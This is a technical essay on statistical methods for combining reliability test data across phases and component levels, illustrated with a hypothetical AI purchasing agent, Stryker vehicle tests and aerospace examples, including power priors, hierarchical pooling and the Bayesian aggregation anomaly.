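The most realistic test phase is usually the shortest. The purchasing agent failed on 4 of 20 real requests in its pilot, and on 9 of 60 requests that people had written for the sandbox test. An assessor who wants the failure probability on real requests has to decide how much weight to give the 60 sandbox runs. To separate this question from reliability growth, suppose that the developers changed nothing between the two phases.

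The assessor can ignore the sandbox runs, pool them with the pilot runs as if they came from a single test, or count each one as a fraction of a pilot run. Ignoring them discards evidence about the same program, while pooling assumes the program fails equally often in both phases. The counts are consistent with that assumption but too small to confirm it. If the pilot's true failure probability were 30%, twice the sandbox rate, 20 runs would still produce four or fewer failures 24% of the time.

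### Discounting with a power prior

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a new trial follows an older one, and one of their tools is the power prior. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, and uses the result to build the prior for the new data. For the sandbox, the likelihood p^9 · (1−p)^51 becomes

p^(9w) · (1−p)^(51w)

The earlier phase's failures and successes are each multiplied by w. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets this as adding w times the old number of patients to the new study. With a uniform prior, 9 failures and 51 successes from the earlier phase, and 4 failures and 16 successes from the pilot, the posterior for the purchasing agent's failure probability is Beta(5 + 9w, 17 + 51w).

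| Weight on sandbox data | Sandbox runs counted | Mean failure probability | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore) | 0 | 0.227 | 0.082 to 0.419 |
| 0.5 (discount) | 30 | 0.183 | 0.091 to 0.297 |
| 1 (pool) | 60 | 0.171 | 0.098 to 0.259 |

When the new data are scarce, even a small weight on the earlier phase's data moves the estimate a lot. A weight of 0.25 lowers the mean to 0.196, which is more than half the way from the mean when the earlier data are ignored to the mean when they are fully pooled.

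Discounting makes the old data count for less, but it doesn't correct them. If the sandbox requests were easier than real ones, the 15% sandbox failure rate understates the failure rate in real use, and any weight above zero pulls the estimate towards 15%. A fixed weight also doesn't adjust for the number of old tests. At half weight, 6,000 sandbox runs would count as 3,000 pilot runs and far outweigh the 20 real ones.

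### Giving each phase its own failure rate

A hierarchical model handles the size problem better. It gives each phase its own failure probability and assumes that these probabilities come from a common distribution. Analysts usually work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and for phase j they write

log-odds of p_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where μ is the average across phases and τ is the standard deviation between them. If τ is zero, the phases have identical failure probabilities and the model pools them fully. If τ is very large, one phase says almost nothing about another. In between, the model pulls each phase's estimate towards the average, and pulls hardest on the phases with the fewest tests. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

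The two methods are closely related. Let s² be the sampling variance of the sandbox log-odds. With no other information about μ, the sandbox result predicts the pilot's log-odds with variance s² + 2τ², because each phase can stray from the average. A power prior predicts it with variance s²/w. Setting the two equal gives

w = s² / (s² + 2τ²)

This holds for normally distributed estimates and approximately for counts. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) works out the correspondence more generally.

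The formula converts a weight into a claim about how much the phases differ, which an engineer can dispute. For the sandbox, s² is about 1/9 + 1/51, or 0.13, so a weight of 0.5 implies a τ of about 0.26. The odds of failure would then typically differ between phases by a factor of about 1.4, as between failure probabilities of 15% and 20%. With the same τ, 600 sandbox runs at the same failure rate would get a weight of only 0.09 and count as about 55 pilot runs. No number of sandbox runs would count as more than 60 pilot runs, because more runs reduce the uncertainty about the sandbox but not the uncertainty about how it differs from the pilot.

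### Why two phases cannot settle the weight

The analyst can also put a prior on the weight w and update it according to how well the phases agree, but Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that this hardly works with only two data sets. Starting from a uniform prior on w, the best possible result is a Beta(3/2, 1) distribution, even if both data sets are enormous and agree perfectly. The probability that w exceeds one half then rises from 50% to just 65%. In their example, two trials of the same drug had event rates of 71.5% and 70.9%, and the distribution of w barely moved.

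For the purchasing agent, the same calculation raises that probability from 50% to about 55%. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the weight w gives a mean failure probability of 0.185, almost exactly what the assessor would get by fixing w at one half.

The relevant sample size for estimating τ, the between-phase standard deviation in the log-odds of failure, is the number of data sets, not the number of tests in them. Even if an assessor knew the log-odds in two phases exactly, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.45 to 32 times the observed standard deviation.

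Disagreement between the data sets affects the estimated weight more strongly than agreement does. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that, as the data sets grow, any discrepancy between them drives the estimated weight to zero. Sandbox and real requests will never have exactly the same failure probability, so in a large enough study the assessor would end up discarding the sandbox runs. By then the assessor would have enough pilot runs not to need the sandbox ones.

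Another option is to pick the weight that makes the new data most probable. For the purchasing agent this means full pooling, but the pilot result is only about 6% more probable at full weight than at half weight, which is very weak evidence for treating the two phases as identical.

With two phases, the weight given to the earlier results is a judgement. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, illustrate this with invented data on a bomb that failed 2 of 14 tests after failing 3 of 17 earlier ones. They count the 17 earlier tests as seven because the conditions had been only partly realistic. Counting them as five or ten would also be reasonable.

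*Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed weights, which shows whether the choice of weight affects the decision. Suppose the company will continue with the purchasing agent, under full review, only if the upper end of the interval is below one third. The agent passes at half weight and at full weight but fails on the pilot data alone, so the company would need to justify its choice of weight.

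### The Stryker vehicles

The US Army's Stryker is a family of wheeled armoured vehicles built on a common chassis. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues combined results from the 2003 developmental and operational tests of eight variants. Developmental tests check a system against its specifications under controlled conditions. In operational tests, typical users run the system in conditions close to real service. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, failures that put a vehicle out of service or keep it from entering service.

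In the developmental tests, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In the two-week operational test, they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles. The roads, drivers and mission lengths differed between the phases, but the Army made no major changes to the vehicles between late developmental testing and the operational test.

The usual Pentagon analysis estimates each variant's reliability from its operational data alone and assumes a constant failure rate. Four of the eight variants had two aborts or fewer, so some of the resulting intervals are very wide. Dickinson and colleagues instead modelled the miles between aborts with a Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change with distance. Each variant has its own scale parameter η_j, drawn from a common distribution. In the operational test, the scale becomes δη_j,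 with the same factor δ for every variant. The priors were nearly flat, and δ could be above or below 1.

The estimate of δ was 0.83, so the vehicles went about 17% fewer miles between aborts in the operational test. Even with 199 aborts, some doubt remained about whether reliability had dropped. The 95% credible interval for δ ran from 0.53 to 1.26, and the probability of a drop was 83%.

| Variant | Operational aborts | Miles between aborts, operational data alone (95% interval) | Miles between aborts, combined data (95% interval) |
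|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Antitank missile | 12 | 861 (493 to 1,667) | 1,541 (870 to 2,649) |
| Mortar carrier | 4 | 1,130 (441 to 4,148) | 1,175 (504 to 2,412) |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
| Commander's | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
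| Fire support | 1 | 2,306 (414 to 91,082) | 2,114 (994 to 4,247) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | none (at least 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

The intervals became much narrower where the operational test had produced few aborts. The commander's vehicle is the most persuasive case. No single commander's vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test, and the developmental data gave about 2,200 miles between aborts, so 8,494 miles was not a believable average. The medical vehicle had no developmental data, and its estimate comes almost entirely from the other seven variants.

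For the three variants with the most operational aborts, the intervals became wider in miles and the estimates rose by between 50% and 110%. The new estimates for the infantry carrier and the engineer vehicle are above the upper limits of their operational-only intervals. The infantry carrier's estimate also rose from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it.

Borrowing is only part of the explanation, because the analysis also replaced the constant failure rate with a Weibull curve, fitted so that the failure rate falls with distance since the last abort. Under that curve, a short test will show more aborts per mile even if its conditions are no harsher. Fitting a constant failure rate and a common phase factor to the published totals gives a factor of about 0.63 instead of 0.83. The estimate for the infantry carrier is then about 930 miles, which is below the requirement. The choice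 of curve therefore affected the verdict as much as the decision to combine the data.

The common factor is questionable too. The engineer vehicle's miles between aborts fell from 717 to 290, while the fire support vehicle's showed no drop, although it had only one operational abort. A model could give each variant its own factor and partially pool the factors. Dickinson and colleagues describe their combined estimates as more accurate as well as more precise, but they don't check that accuracy against the vehicles' later record in the field.

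A model's assumptions can also produce the improvement it shows. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman give an invented example of four vehicles in three test phases. Separate analyses of each phase show improvement in two of the vehicles, while the combined model shows it in all four. They acknowledge that their model assumes reliability will rise from each phase to the next.

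### Systems usually do worse in operational tests

The Stryker's drop was fairly typical. Dickinson and colleagues report that reliability in vehicle programmes typically falls by 20% to 50% in operational testing. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares developmental and operational results for 44 Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004, and describes developmental estimates as often optimistic. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, reports that only 56% of the systems that went through operational tests from 1997 to 2013 met their reliability thresholds. Some of those systems may have fallen short in development too, so that figure doesn't measure the gap between phases.

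The National Research Council attributes the gap to four features of developmental tests. The users are highly trained, there is no enemy, the operators often know what will happen next, and simulations stand in for some of the system's functions.

One of its examples is a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and ran on external power while contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. When analysts reweighted the results by the operational profile, which is the expected mix of missions, the turret's share rose to 23.9%. In the operational test, where soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, the share was 60.4%. Reweighting brought the estimate closer to the operational result, but it could not reproduce stresses that were absent from the developmental test.

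If the gap has a known direction, it makes more sense to shift the old estimate than to discount it. Wayne (2013), in *Methodology for Assessing Reliability Growth Using Multiple Information Sources*, does this with an uncertain factor γ:

operational mean time between failures = (1 − γ) · developmental mean time between failures

The analyst gives γ a probability distribution and sets its average by looking at similar past systems or by comparing the likely failure modes with the test environment. This distribution shifts and widens the developmental result, which then becomes the prior for the operational test.

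The difference from a power prior can be large. Suppose past agents had shown the same 20% to 50% drop as military vehicles. The pilot failure rate would then be 1.25 to 2 times the sandbox rate, so a 15% failure probability in the sandbox would become 19% to 30% in the pilot. A power prior would instead pull the estimate towards 15%.

### From sandbox to pilot to wider release

There is no good reason to apply the military percentages to AI agents, but the causes behind them apply fairly well. Developers who write sandbox requests know how to phrase them clearly. The test tools may never time out or return a half-finished record, and the agent receives no fraudulent invoices. A pilot on real requests removes some of these advantages.

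Wider release changes the conditions again. Pilot users may be volunteers who are patient with the agent, whereas the rest of the staff may send vaguer requests or use it for purchases that nobody anticipated. The company may also connect new tools or relax its review of orders. The gap between pilot and release could therefore be larger or smaller than the one between sandbox and pilot. It is also harder to account for, because the company decides on release before it has any release data that could correct a bad assumption.

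The statistical tools for this already exist in AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute that partially pools results across models, subject areas and tasks. One example covers four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so the team compared a statistical model that gives each task its own success probability with one that does not. The *HiBayES* software works directly on logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

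An analyst could add the test phase as another level of such a model, although the worked examples don't do this. The analyst would then need to choose the prior on the spread between phases carefully. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior with a scale of 0.1, in log-odds, for the spread between coding and reasoning scores. With thousands of questions in each area, the data easily outweighed the prior, and the estimates came out at 47% and 84%. The purchasing agent's 80 runs are too few to do that. By the formula above, a τ of 0.1 gives the sandbox runs a weight of 0.87, so this seemingly technical choice would pool the two phases almost completely.

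Other recent work on evaluation statistics differs on whether to use prior evidence at all. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to score language models and supports reusing earlier evidence "when justified". The evalstats tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a frequentist approach, although one of the intervals it recommends leans Bayesian. With either approach, evaluators still have to judge how similar the two test phases are.

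To estimate the discount instead of assuming it, a company would need to follow many agents through the same phases and divide each agent's pilot failure rate by its sandbox failure rate. The average of these ratios estimates the shift, and their spread indicates how far the next agent might differ from it. With exactly measured ratios, the 95% confidence interval for the spread would run from 0.69 to 1.83 times the observed value with ten agents, and from 0.80 to 1.34 times with 30. The National Research Council recommends a database of this kind for weapons, and considers combining developmental and operational data a difficult research problem with only a few worked cases.

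Actual ratios would be much noisier. The purchasing agent's ratio is 20% to 15%, or 1.33, but with so few runs its standard error is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The analysis would have to separate this sampling noise from real differences between agents.

Selection can also distort the record. If only agents that do well in the sandbox go on to a pilot, some will have passed by luck and will do worse in the pilot even if the requests are no harder. The measured gap between sandbox and pilot results would still help predict how the next agent that passes the same sandbox test will do in its pilot. If the company made that test stricter or more lenient, it would have to estimate the gap again.

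## Pooling component tests with tests of the whole system

Most of the evidence about the purchasing agent comes from 1,200 component tests; only 80 runs tested the assembled agent. An analyst can't combine the two kinds of test with a discount weight, because a retrieval test and a complete purchase request measure different probabilities. Instead, the analyst needs an equation that gives the reliability of the whole system in terms of the reliability of its parts, so that one statistical model can use every test. If the equation is wrong, though, the many component tests can outweigh the few system tests that would have revealed the error.

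### The pooled likelihood

Let R_j be the reliability of component j on one demand. If three components are in series and fail independently, the reliability of the system is

R = R_1 · R_2 · R_3

For a redundant pair, where the system works if either component works, R would be 1 − (1 − R_1)(1 − R_2). The remaining steps are the same for any arrangement.

Each set of tests gets its own likelihood. A component that worked s_j times and failed f_j times contributes R_j^(s_j) · (1 − R_j)^(f_j). If the whole system worked s times and failed f times, those tests contribute (R_1R_2R_3)^s · (1 − R_1R_2R_3)^f, so the system has no separate parameter. If the tests are independent, the analyst multiplies all these terms by one another and by a prior for each component. This gives a joint posterior for the component reliabilities, and the distribution of their product is the posterior for the system's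 reliability.

Wilson and Fronczyk write this out for an invented series system. Its components passed 8 of 10, 7 of 9 and 3 of 4 tests, and the whole system passed 10 of 12. The likelihood is

R_1^8 (1 − R_1)^2 · R_2^7 (1 − R_2)^2 · R_3^3 (1 − R_3) · (R_1R_2R_3)^10 (1 − R_1R_2R_3)^2

The component tests alone suggest a system reliability of 0.47, and the system tests alone suggest 0.83. With so few tests, chance could explain the difference. Maximising the pooled likelihood gives 0.68. Pooling also raises the component estimates, because the system passed 10 of 12 tests, more than the component tests alone would predict. The estimate for the third component, which had only four tests of its own, rises from 0.75 to 0.90, while the estimate for the first, which had ten, rises only from 0.80 to 0.87.

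The posterior has no standard formula, but Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes a way to simulate it in a few lines of code. The analyst draws a reliability for each component from the posterior based on its own tests, multiplies the draws, and simulates the system tests at the resulting reliability. The analyst keeps the draws if the simulated number of successes matches the real number, and discards them otherwise. The remaining draws are an exact sample from the pooled posterior.

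### System failures with a partly known cause

When a series system passes a test, every component must have worked, so the run counts as one success for each. A failure shows only that at least one component failed, which has probability 1 − R_1R_2R_3. The tester often knows a little more, for example from an agent's transcript.

Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, give a likelihood for such cases, which they take from a 2005 study led by Christine Anderson-Cook. For each test, the analyst lists the components known to have worked (C1), those known to have failed (C2), and a group of which at least one failed (C3). The test contributes

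[product of R_k over C1] · [product of (1 − R_k) over C2] · [1 − product of R_k over C3]

and the analyst leaves out any bracket whose list is empty. Suppose a transcript shows that the purchasing agent retrieved the right record and then ordered the wrong item, but the reviewer can't tell whether planning or tool use was at fault. That run contributes R_1 · (1 − R_2R_3). If planning was clearly at fault and the run stopped there, the contribution is R_1 · (1 − R_2). Tool use doesn't appear, because the run never tested it.

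Anderson-Cook's team applied the method to a two-component series system. Its engineers had been fitting a curve to pass/fail results for the full system at different ages. The new analysis added measurements of whether components still met their specifications. These were available for older components and greatly narrowed the uncertainty about older systems. The data are proprietary and the published graphs have no real units, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement or compare the estimates with later failures.

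### Different kinds of data for each component

Some components can have data other than pass/fail results. Wilson and colleagues work through a simulated series system with three components that deteriorate with age, and each component has a different kind of data.

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| Component 1 | 200 pass/fail tests at eight ages up to 20 years, with 9 failures, 6 of them at 20 years |
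| Component 2 | 8 failures at ages from 14.1 to 33.5 years, and 17 units still working when last observed |
| Component 3 | 10 measurements of gradual wear, and 80 units of which 78 were still working at 20 years |
| Whole system | 75 pass/fail tests at five ages, with 1 failure at age 0 and 3 at 20 years |

The team fitted a suitable model to each component, such as a Weibull curve for the lifetimes of component 2. Each model gives the probability that its component works at age t, and multiplying the three probabilities gives the system's reliability at that age. The pooled analysis found that component 2 causes most of the unreliability in young systems, while the other two matter more in old ones. The four system failures alone could not have shown this. A team testing an AI agent could likewise combine pass/fail planning tests with response times for a tool that fails when it takes too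 long. But simulated data can't show whether a real system behaves like a series of independent parts.

In another example from Wilson and colleagues, three components have 20 recorded lifetimes each and the system has 10. They judge that the 60 component tests improved the system estimate, but that even 20 more system tests would have improved it more.

Component tests can count for more than that when the results are pass/fail. If the series equation is correct, n tests of every part narrow the estimate about as much as n runs of the whole system, because the analyst can group one test of each part and treat the group as a run. The purchasing agent's 1,200 component tests would then be equivalent to about 400 runs of the assembled agent.

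### Maximum likelihood

*Incorporating Component and System Test Data into the Same Assessment* presented a Bayesian procedure in 1976. It said that when system tests reveal nothing about individual components, classical techniques can use both kinds of data only in trivial cases. Maranzano and Spall (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, combine the two kinds of data without a prior. They find the component reliabilities that make all the test results together most probable, with the equation determining the system's reliability from those of the components. To get a confidence interval, they simulate many sets of results from the fitted model, re-estimate the reliability from each, and look at the spread of the estimates.

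One of Maranzano and Spall's examples treats an aircraft and its connection to an air-to-air missile as nine subsystems in series. Each subsystem was tested 130 or 250 times, and the product of the nine success rates is 0.954. The full system passed 191 of 205 tests, a success rate of 0.932. The combined reliability estimate is 0.941, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.920 to 0.961. Pooling is defensible here because a system with a reliability of 0.954 would fail 14 or more of 205 tests about 10% of the time. An earlier Bayesian analysis of the same tests gave 0.927, which is lower than both the subsystem and full-system figures. Maranzano and Spall attribute the difference to that analysis's priors, which the next section covers.

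When they increased the number of system tests to 1,000 with the same success rate, the estimate moved to 0.935 and the width of the interval shrank from 0.041 to 0.024. Giving 1,000 tests to a single subsystem barely changed the width, because the other eight were as uncertain as before.

In a second example, the two levels of testing conflict. Maranzano and Spall altered the test data for a reactor's emergency cooling system so that the subsystem tests implied a failure probability of about 0.00015, while the full system failed 5 of 500 tests. The combined estimate is 0.0042. To reach it, the model raised the failure probability of one type of valve from 1% to 6.2%. That valve had failed once in 100 tests, and a valve with a 6.2% failure probability would fail at most once in 100 tests only about 1% of the time. The model adjusted this valve's estimate because the valve had few tests and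 a strong influence on the system. An engineer who trusted the output might replace a good valve when the real problem was a mistake in the system diagram.

### The pooled estimate for the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent's retrieval, planning and tool use succeeded in 99%, 98% and 97% of their component tests. Multiplying these rates gives 0.941, which predicts about 3.5 failures in 60 sandbox runs, but the agent failed nine times.

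| Tests used | Estimated reliability | 95% interval | Failures expected in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components only | 0.941 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 3.5 |
| Components and sandbox runs | 0.929 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 4.2 |
| Sandbox runs only | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 9 |

The estimates in the table are maximum-likelihood values. The first two intervals are credible intervals with a flat prior on each component, and the last is a confidence interval. With those priors, the posterior mean for the pooled data is 0.923, below the table's 0.929.

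The pooled estimate of about 0.93 is close to the component product and at the top of the range that the sandbox runs alone support. It is almost exactly a weighted average. Counting the component tests as 400 runs with a reliability of 0.941 and the sandbox tests as 60 runs with a reliability of 0.85 gives 0.929. To fit the nine sandbox failures, the model raises each component's failure rate by about a fifth, to 1.2%, 2.4% and 3.6%.

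More sandbox runs would help only slowly. With 600 runs and the same 15% failure rate, the pooled estimate would still be 0.89. More component tests would make the estimate worse. If the company ran 4,000 tests of each part and saw the same failure rates, the pooled estimate would rise to 0.94, even though nobody had run the assembled agent again. Component tests are cheap and easy to automate, so a team could inflate the estimate this way without meaning to.

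Finding the cause of each failure doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the transcripts show that one sandbox failure came from retrieval, three from planning and five from tool use, and that each run stopped at its first failure. Adding those results to the component records again gives an estimate of 0.929. The causes still help locate the conflict, because tool use would have failed in 5 of the 56 sandbox runs that reached it (9%), compared with 3% in its component tests.

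### Checking the fit

The pooled output doesn't show that the component tests and whole-system tests disagree. Its interval is about as narrow as the one from the component tests alone, because the model assumes that the series equation is exact and that any discrepancy is due to chance. Analysts need to check that assumption separately.

The simplest check before pooling is to predict the sandbox result from the component tests. If the component failure rates were exactly 1%, 2% and 3%, the probability of nine or more failures in 60 runs would be about 0.8%. Allowing for uncertainty in these rates with flat priors raises the probability to about 2%, which is still good reason to doubt the equation or the component data. The pilot adds to this doubt, with four failures in 20 runs where the component product predicts about one, although its requests may also have been harder.

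Botts's simulation method provides a similar warning through the share of draws that survive, which requires no extra work to obtain. Only about one draw in 70 would produce exactly nine failures and survive, whereas about one in five would survive if the agent had failed three times. An analyst who looks only at the surviving draws won't notice how many the program discarded.

Wilson and Fronczyk recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. This check is easier to pass when the model has already been fitted to the results being checked. Simulations from the pooled posterior produce nine or more sandbox failures about 5% of the time, so an analyst using a 5% threshold might accept the model. It is better to predict the sandbox failures from the component tests alone.

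When the check fails, the company shouldn't report 0.93 as the agent's reliability. The sandbox estimate of 0.85 is less precise, but it doesn't depend on the series equation. The component results can still help developers find the cause of the gap. A more elaborate model, described in a later section, could add a term for failures that arise only when the parts work together.

Maranzano and Spall show how much less useful component tests become when the equation may be wrong. They planned tests of the aircraft system assuming that the equation could be off by five percentage points and that testing all nine subsystems once costs a quarter as much as one full-system test. They would need 29 full-system tests to reach their target accuracy without subsystem tests. The cheapest mixture they list uses 22 full-system tests and 21 sets of subsystem tests, and costs only 6% less than that. A plan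 with 17 full-system tests and 50 sets of subsystem tests costs more than the 29 full-system tests.

### Counting the same run twice

Agent test software often scores individual steps as well as the final result, so the 60 sandbox runs might also produce 60 retrieval results, plus planning and tool-use results. Adding these step scores to the component records and also entering the 60 outcomes as system tests would treat results from the same runs as independent. Graves, Hamada and colleagues (2008) call this a mistake in *Using simultaneous higher-level and partial lower-level data in reliability assessments*.

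The error is easiest to see if every run succeeds. Sixty successful runs contribute R^60 to the likelihood. If the analyst also enters 60 successes for each component, those contribute another R_1^60 · R_2^60 · R_3^60, which is R^60 again. The likelihood is then the same as for 120 successful runs, though only 60 took place. This double counting raises the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability from 95.1% to 97.5%, which wrongly halves the upper bound on the failure rate.

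Each run should enter the likelihood once, with as much detail as the log supports. The lists of working, failed and suspect components described above do this for a series system. For systems with redundancy, Jackson and Mosleh (2012), in *Downwards inference*, build the likelihood from the probabilities of all possible combinations of working and failed components. They warn that treating overlapping records as separate can lose information and produce wrong inferences. Jackson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference with Overlapping Data*, points out that if a redundant system works although one subsystem has failed, the rest must have worked. An analyst who treats the system and subsystem records as separate cannot deduce this.

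Detailed logs may also contain runs that are impossible under the model. For example, the series equation gives zero probability to a run in which retrieval, planning and tool use all pass their step checks but the agent places a wrong order. Such a run is direct evidence that either the equation or the step scoring is wrong, though a hurried analyst might delete it as a logging error.

### When a component passes by the wrong standard

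In the series equation, R_j is the probability that a component does what the rest of the system needs. A component test may measure something else. Suppose the company's retrieval test counts a pass if the right supplier record is in the top five results, but the planning step reads only the first. The 99% success rate from that test is then the wrong value for R_j, because the test counts a pass even when the planning step would read the wrong record.

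The company could rescore the same 400 retrieval tests, this time requiring the right record to come first. If that produced 40 failures instead of 4, retrieval would have a reliability of 0.90 and the component product would fall to 0.856. The predicted number of failures in the 60 sandbox runs would then be 8.7, close to the nine that occurred. A definition of success can also be too strict. If the retrieval test fails any result that includes an irrelevant record, but the planning step ignores such records, the product will underestimate the agent's reliability.

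A close match after rescoring wouldn't prove that retrieval was the cause, because a hidden weakness in planning could produce the same total. The company would have to read the nine transcripts and check whether the right record was further down the list.

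## How the choice of prior moves the combined estimate

The priors probably explain why the earlier Bayesian analysis of the aircraft and missile gave a lower reliability than either the subsystem tests or the full-system tests. Analysts who want to stay neutral often choose a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). For a system with many parts, this prior can affect the estimate more than the test results do.

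### A uniform prior on every part

Suppose a system has ten components in series, and an analyst who wants to assume nothing about their reliability gives each one an independent uniform prior. Each component then has a prior mean reliability of 1/2, so the system's prior mean is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, which amounts to assuming that the system almost never works.

Suppose the system succeeds in all ten runs. Every component must have worked ten times, which raises each component's posterior mean to 11/12 and the system's to (11/12)^10, or about 0.42. If the analyst had put a single uniform prior on the whole system, the same ten runs would have given a mean of 11/12, or about 0.92.

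A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is equivalent to one success and one failure before testing, so using one for each of ten components adds ten imaginary failures, while using one for the whole system adds only one. The system would need 94 straight successes for its posterior mean to reach 0.9 with the component priors, but only eight with the system prior.

The estimate also depends on how many parts the engineers divide the system into. After ten successful runs, uniform component priors give 0.77 for a system divided into three parts, 0.42 for ten and 0.18 for twenty. An AI agent has no natural number of parts, so a developer who splits "retrieval" into query writing, search and ranking would lower the estimate without changing the software.

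Uniform component priors can be optimistic. In a redundant system that works if any of its ten components works, they imply a mean reliability of 0.999 before any testing.

The purchasing agent has only three parts, but the prior still matters when there is little data. The table shows the mean failure probability from each set of whole-agent runs, using only the total number of failures.

| Runs used | Uniform prior on the agent | Uniform prior on each of the three parts |
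|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 4 failures in 20 | 22.7% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox: 9 failures in 60 | 16.1% | 19.0% |

With 400 tests of each part, the choice of prior has little effect on the estimate. From those tests alone, uniform component priors give a mean failure probability of 6.6%, and priors chosen to be roughly uniform for the whole agent give 6.1%. This difference is much smaller than the gap between the estimates from the component tests and the sandbox runs.

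### The same failure, recorded in two ways

Even with the same priors, two analysts can get different answers from the same runs. Engineers call this the Bayesian anomaly. It happens, for example, when the ten components keep their uniform priors and the system fails once in ten runs.

The first analyst knows which component failed and that the other nine worked. The failed component has nine successes and one failure, for a mean of 10/12, and each of the others has a mean of 11/12. The system's posterior mean is

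(10/12) · (11/12)^9 ≈ 0.38

The second analyst knows only that the system failed once. The likelihood is R^9 · (1 − R), where R is the product of the ten component reliabilities. Under the uniform priors, the average of R^k is 1/(k+1)^10, so the posterior mean is

(1/11^10 − 1/12^10) / (1/10^10 − 1/11^10) ≈ 0.36

The second analyst has less information, because more than one component could have failed in that run. Given the priors and the nine successful runs, the probability is 63% that exactly one component failed, 28% that two did and 9% that three or more did. The posterior mean would be 0.38 with one failed component, 0.35 with two and 0.31 with three. Weighting these means by their probabilities gives the second analyst's estimate of 0.36. The first analyst's estimate is slightly higher because they know that only one component failed.

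If all ten runs succeed, the two analysts agree, because every component must have worked and the total leaves nothing out.

### The dispute over the anomaly

Lloyd Philipson, studying rocket launch safety in the 1990s, raised the problem that a system's Bayesian estimate depends on where test experience is applied. Analysts can apply it to the components, or they can first combine the same component priors into a system prior and apply it there. According to Philipson, the two methods give critically different mean estimates, unlike in classical inference. In *The “Bayesian Anomaly” and Its Practical Mitigation*, Philipson (2008) calls this a fundamental logical problem that analysts cannot entirely resolve.

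Reducing the test record to a total can change a classical estimate as well as a Bayesian one. With one failure in ten runs, the classical estimate is 0.9 whether it is calculated from component results or from the system total. But if two different components each fail once, in separate runs, multiplying their success rates gives 0.81, while the system's overall success rate is 0.80.

Guarro and Yau (2009), in *On the nature and practical handling of the Bayesian aggregation anomaly*, set out to explain why component-level and system-level analyses of the same tests give different estimates, and to offer a consistent way to handle the difference. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, retells their answer using a system of two components in series. The system fails once in ten tests, because of the first component. Uniform priors on the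 components give a mean system reliability of 0.764, while a uniform prior on the system gives 0.833. Guarro attributes the difference to the two analyses starting from different beliefs. When he combines the uniform component priors into a system prior and updates it with the system's one failure in ten tests, the result nearly matches the component analysis.

Guarro attributes the small remaining difference to an approximation in his calculations, but an exact calculation still gives 0.761 from the total and 0.764 from the components. His explanation therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in his example, but not the part that comes from knowing which component failed. Philipson's 2008 definition of the anomaly already assumes matching priors, so it properly describes only this remainder.

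Azaiez and Bier (1996), in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, treat the difference between the system-level and component-level estimates as an error and report that exact agreement is extremely unlikely. They derive bounds on the error that are never more than twice its actual size, which can help an analyst decide whether a detailed component study is worth its cost. They regard the component analysis as more accurate, but that holds only if the equation connecting the components is right, which is doubtful for the purchasing agent.

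In *Bayesian aggregation error?*, Johnson (2010) rejects a call for a "basic restructuring of the Bayes procedure" and argues that Bayesian models would be aberrant only if such differences did not arise. The ten-component example supports him, because a model would be ignoring relevant evidence if the identity of the failed component never changed its estimate. I think the arithmetic above settles the logical question, but it doesn't help an analyst choose the priors, which matter far more in practice.

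Philipson's remedy is to make the means and variances at the two levels consistent. This is sensible for the priors, but doing it to the results after testing would discard whatever the engineers had learned by tracing the failure to a component.

### Choosing component priors that suit the system

An analyst can avoid the worst of the problem by deciding what prior is reasonable for the whole system and working back to the components. *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment*, an early technical report, poses the task as finding component priors that together give a uniform system prior. Reese (2014), in *Mixing Apples and Oranges*, a talk on testing missile systems, gives an approximate solution for n similar components in series. Each component's reliability gets a Beta(a, b) prior, in which a counts successes and b counts failures, with

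a = (1 − (2/3)^(1/n)) / ((4/3)^(1/n) − 1)  and  b = a · (2^(1/n) − 1)

These values give the system's reliability the same mean and variance as a uniform distribution. For ten components, the prior is about Beta(1.36, 0.10), so each component starts with a tenth of an imaginary failure instead of a whole one. The table shows the system's posterior mean reliability under each prior.

| Prior | Ten successes in ten runs | One failure, component known | One failure, total only |
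|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each component | 0.419 | 0.381 | 0.365 |
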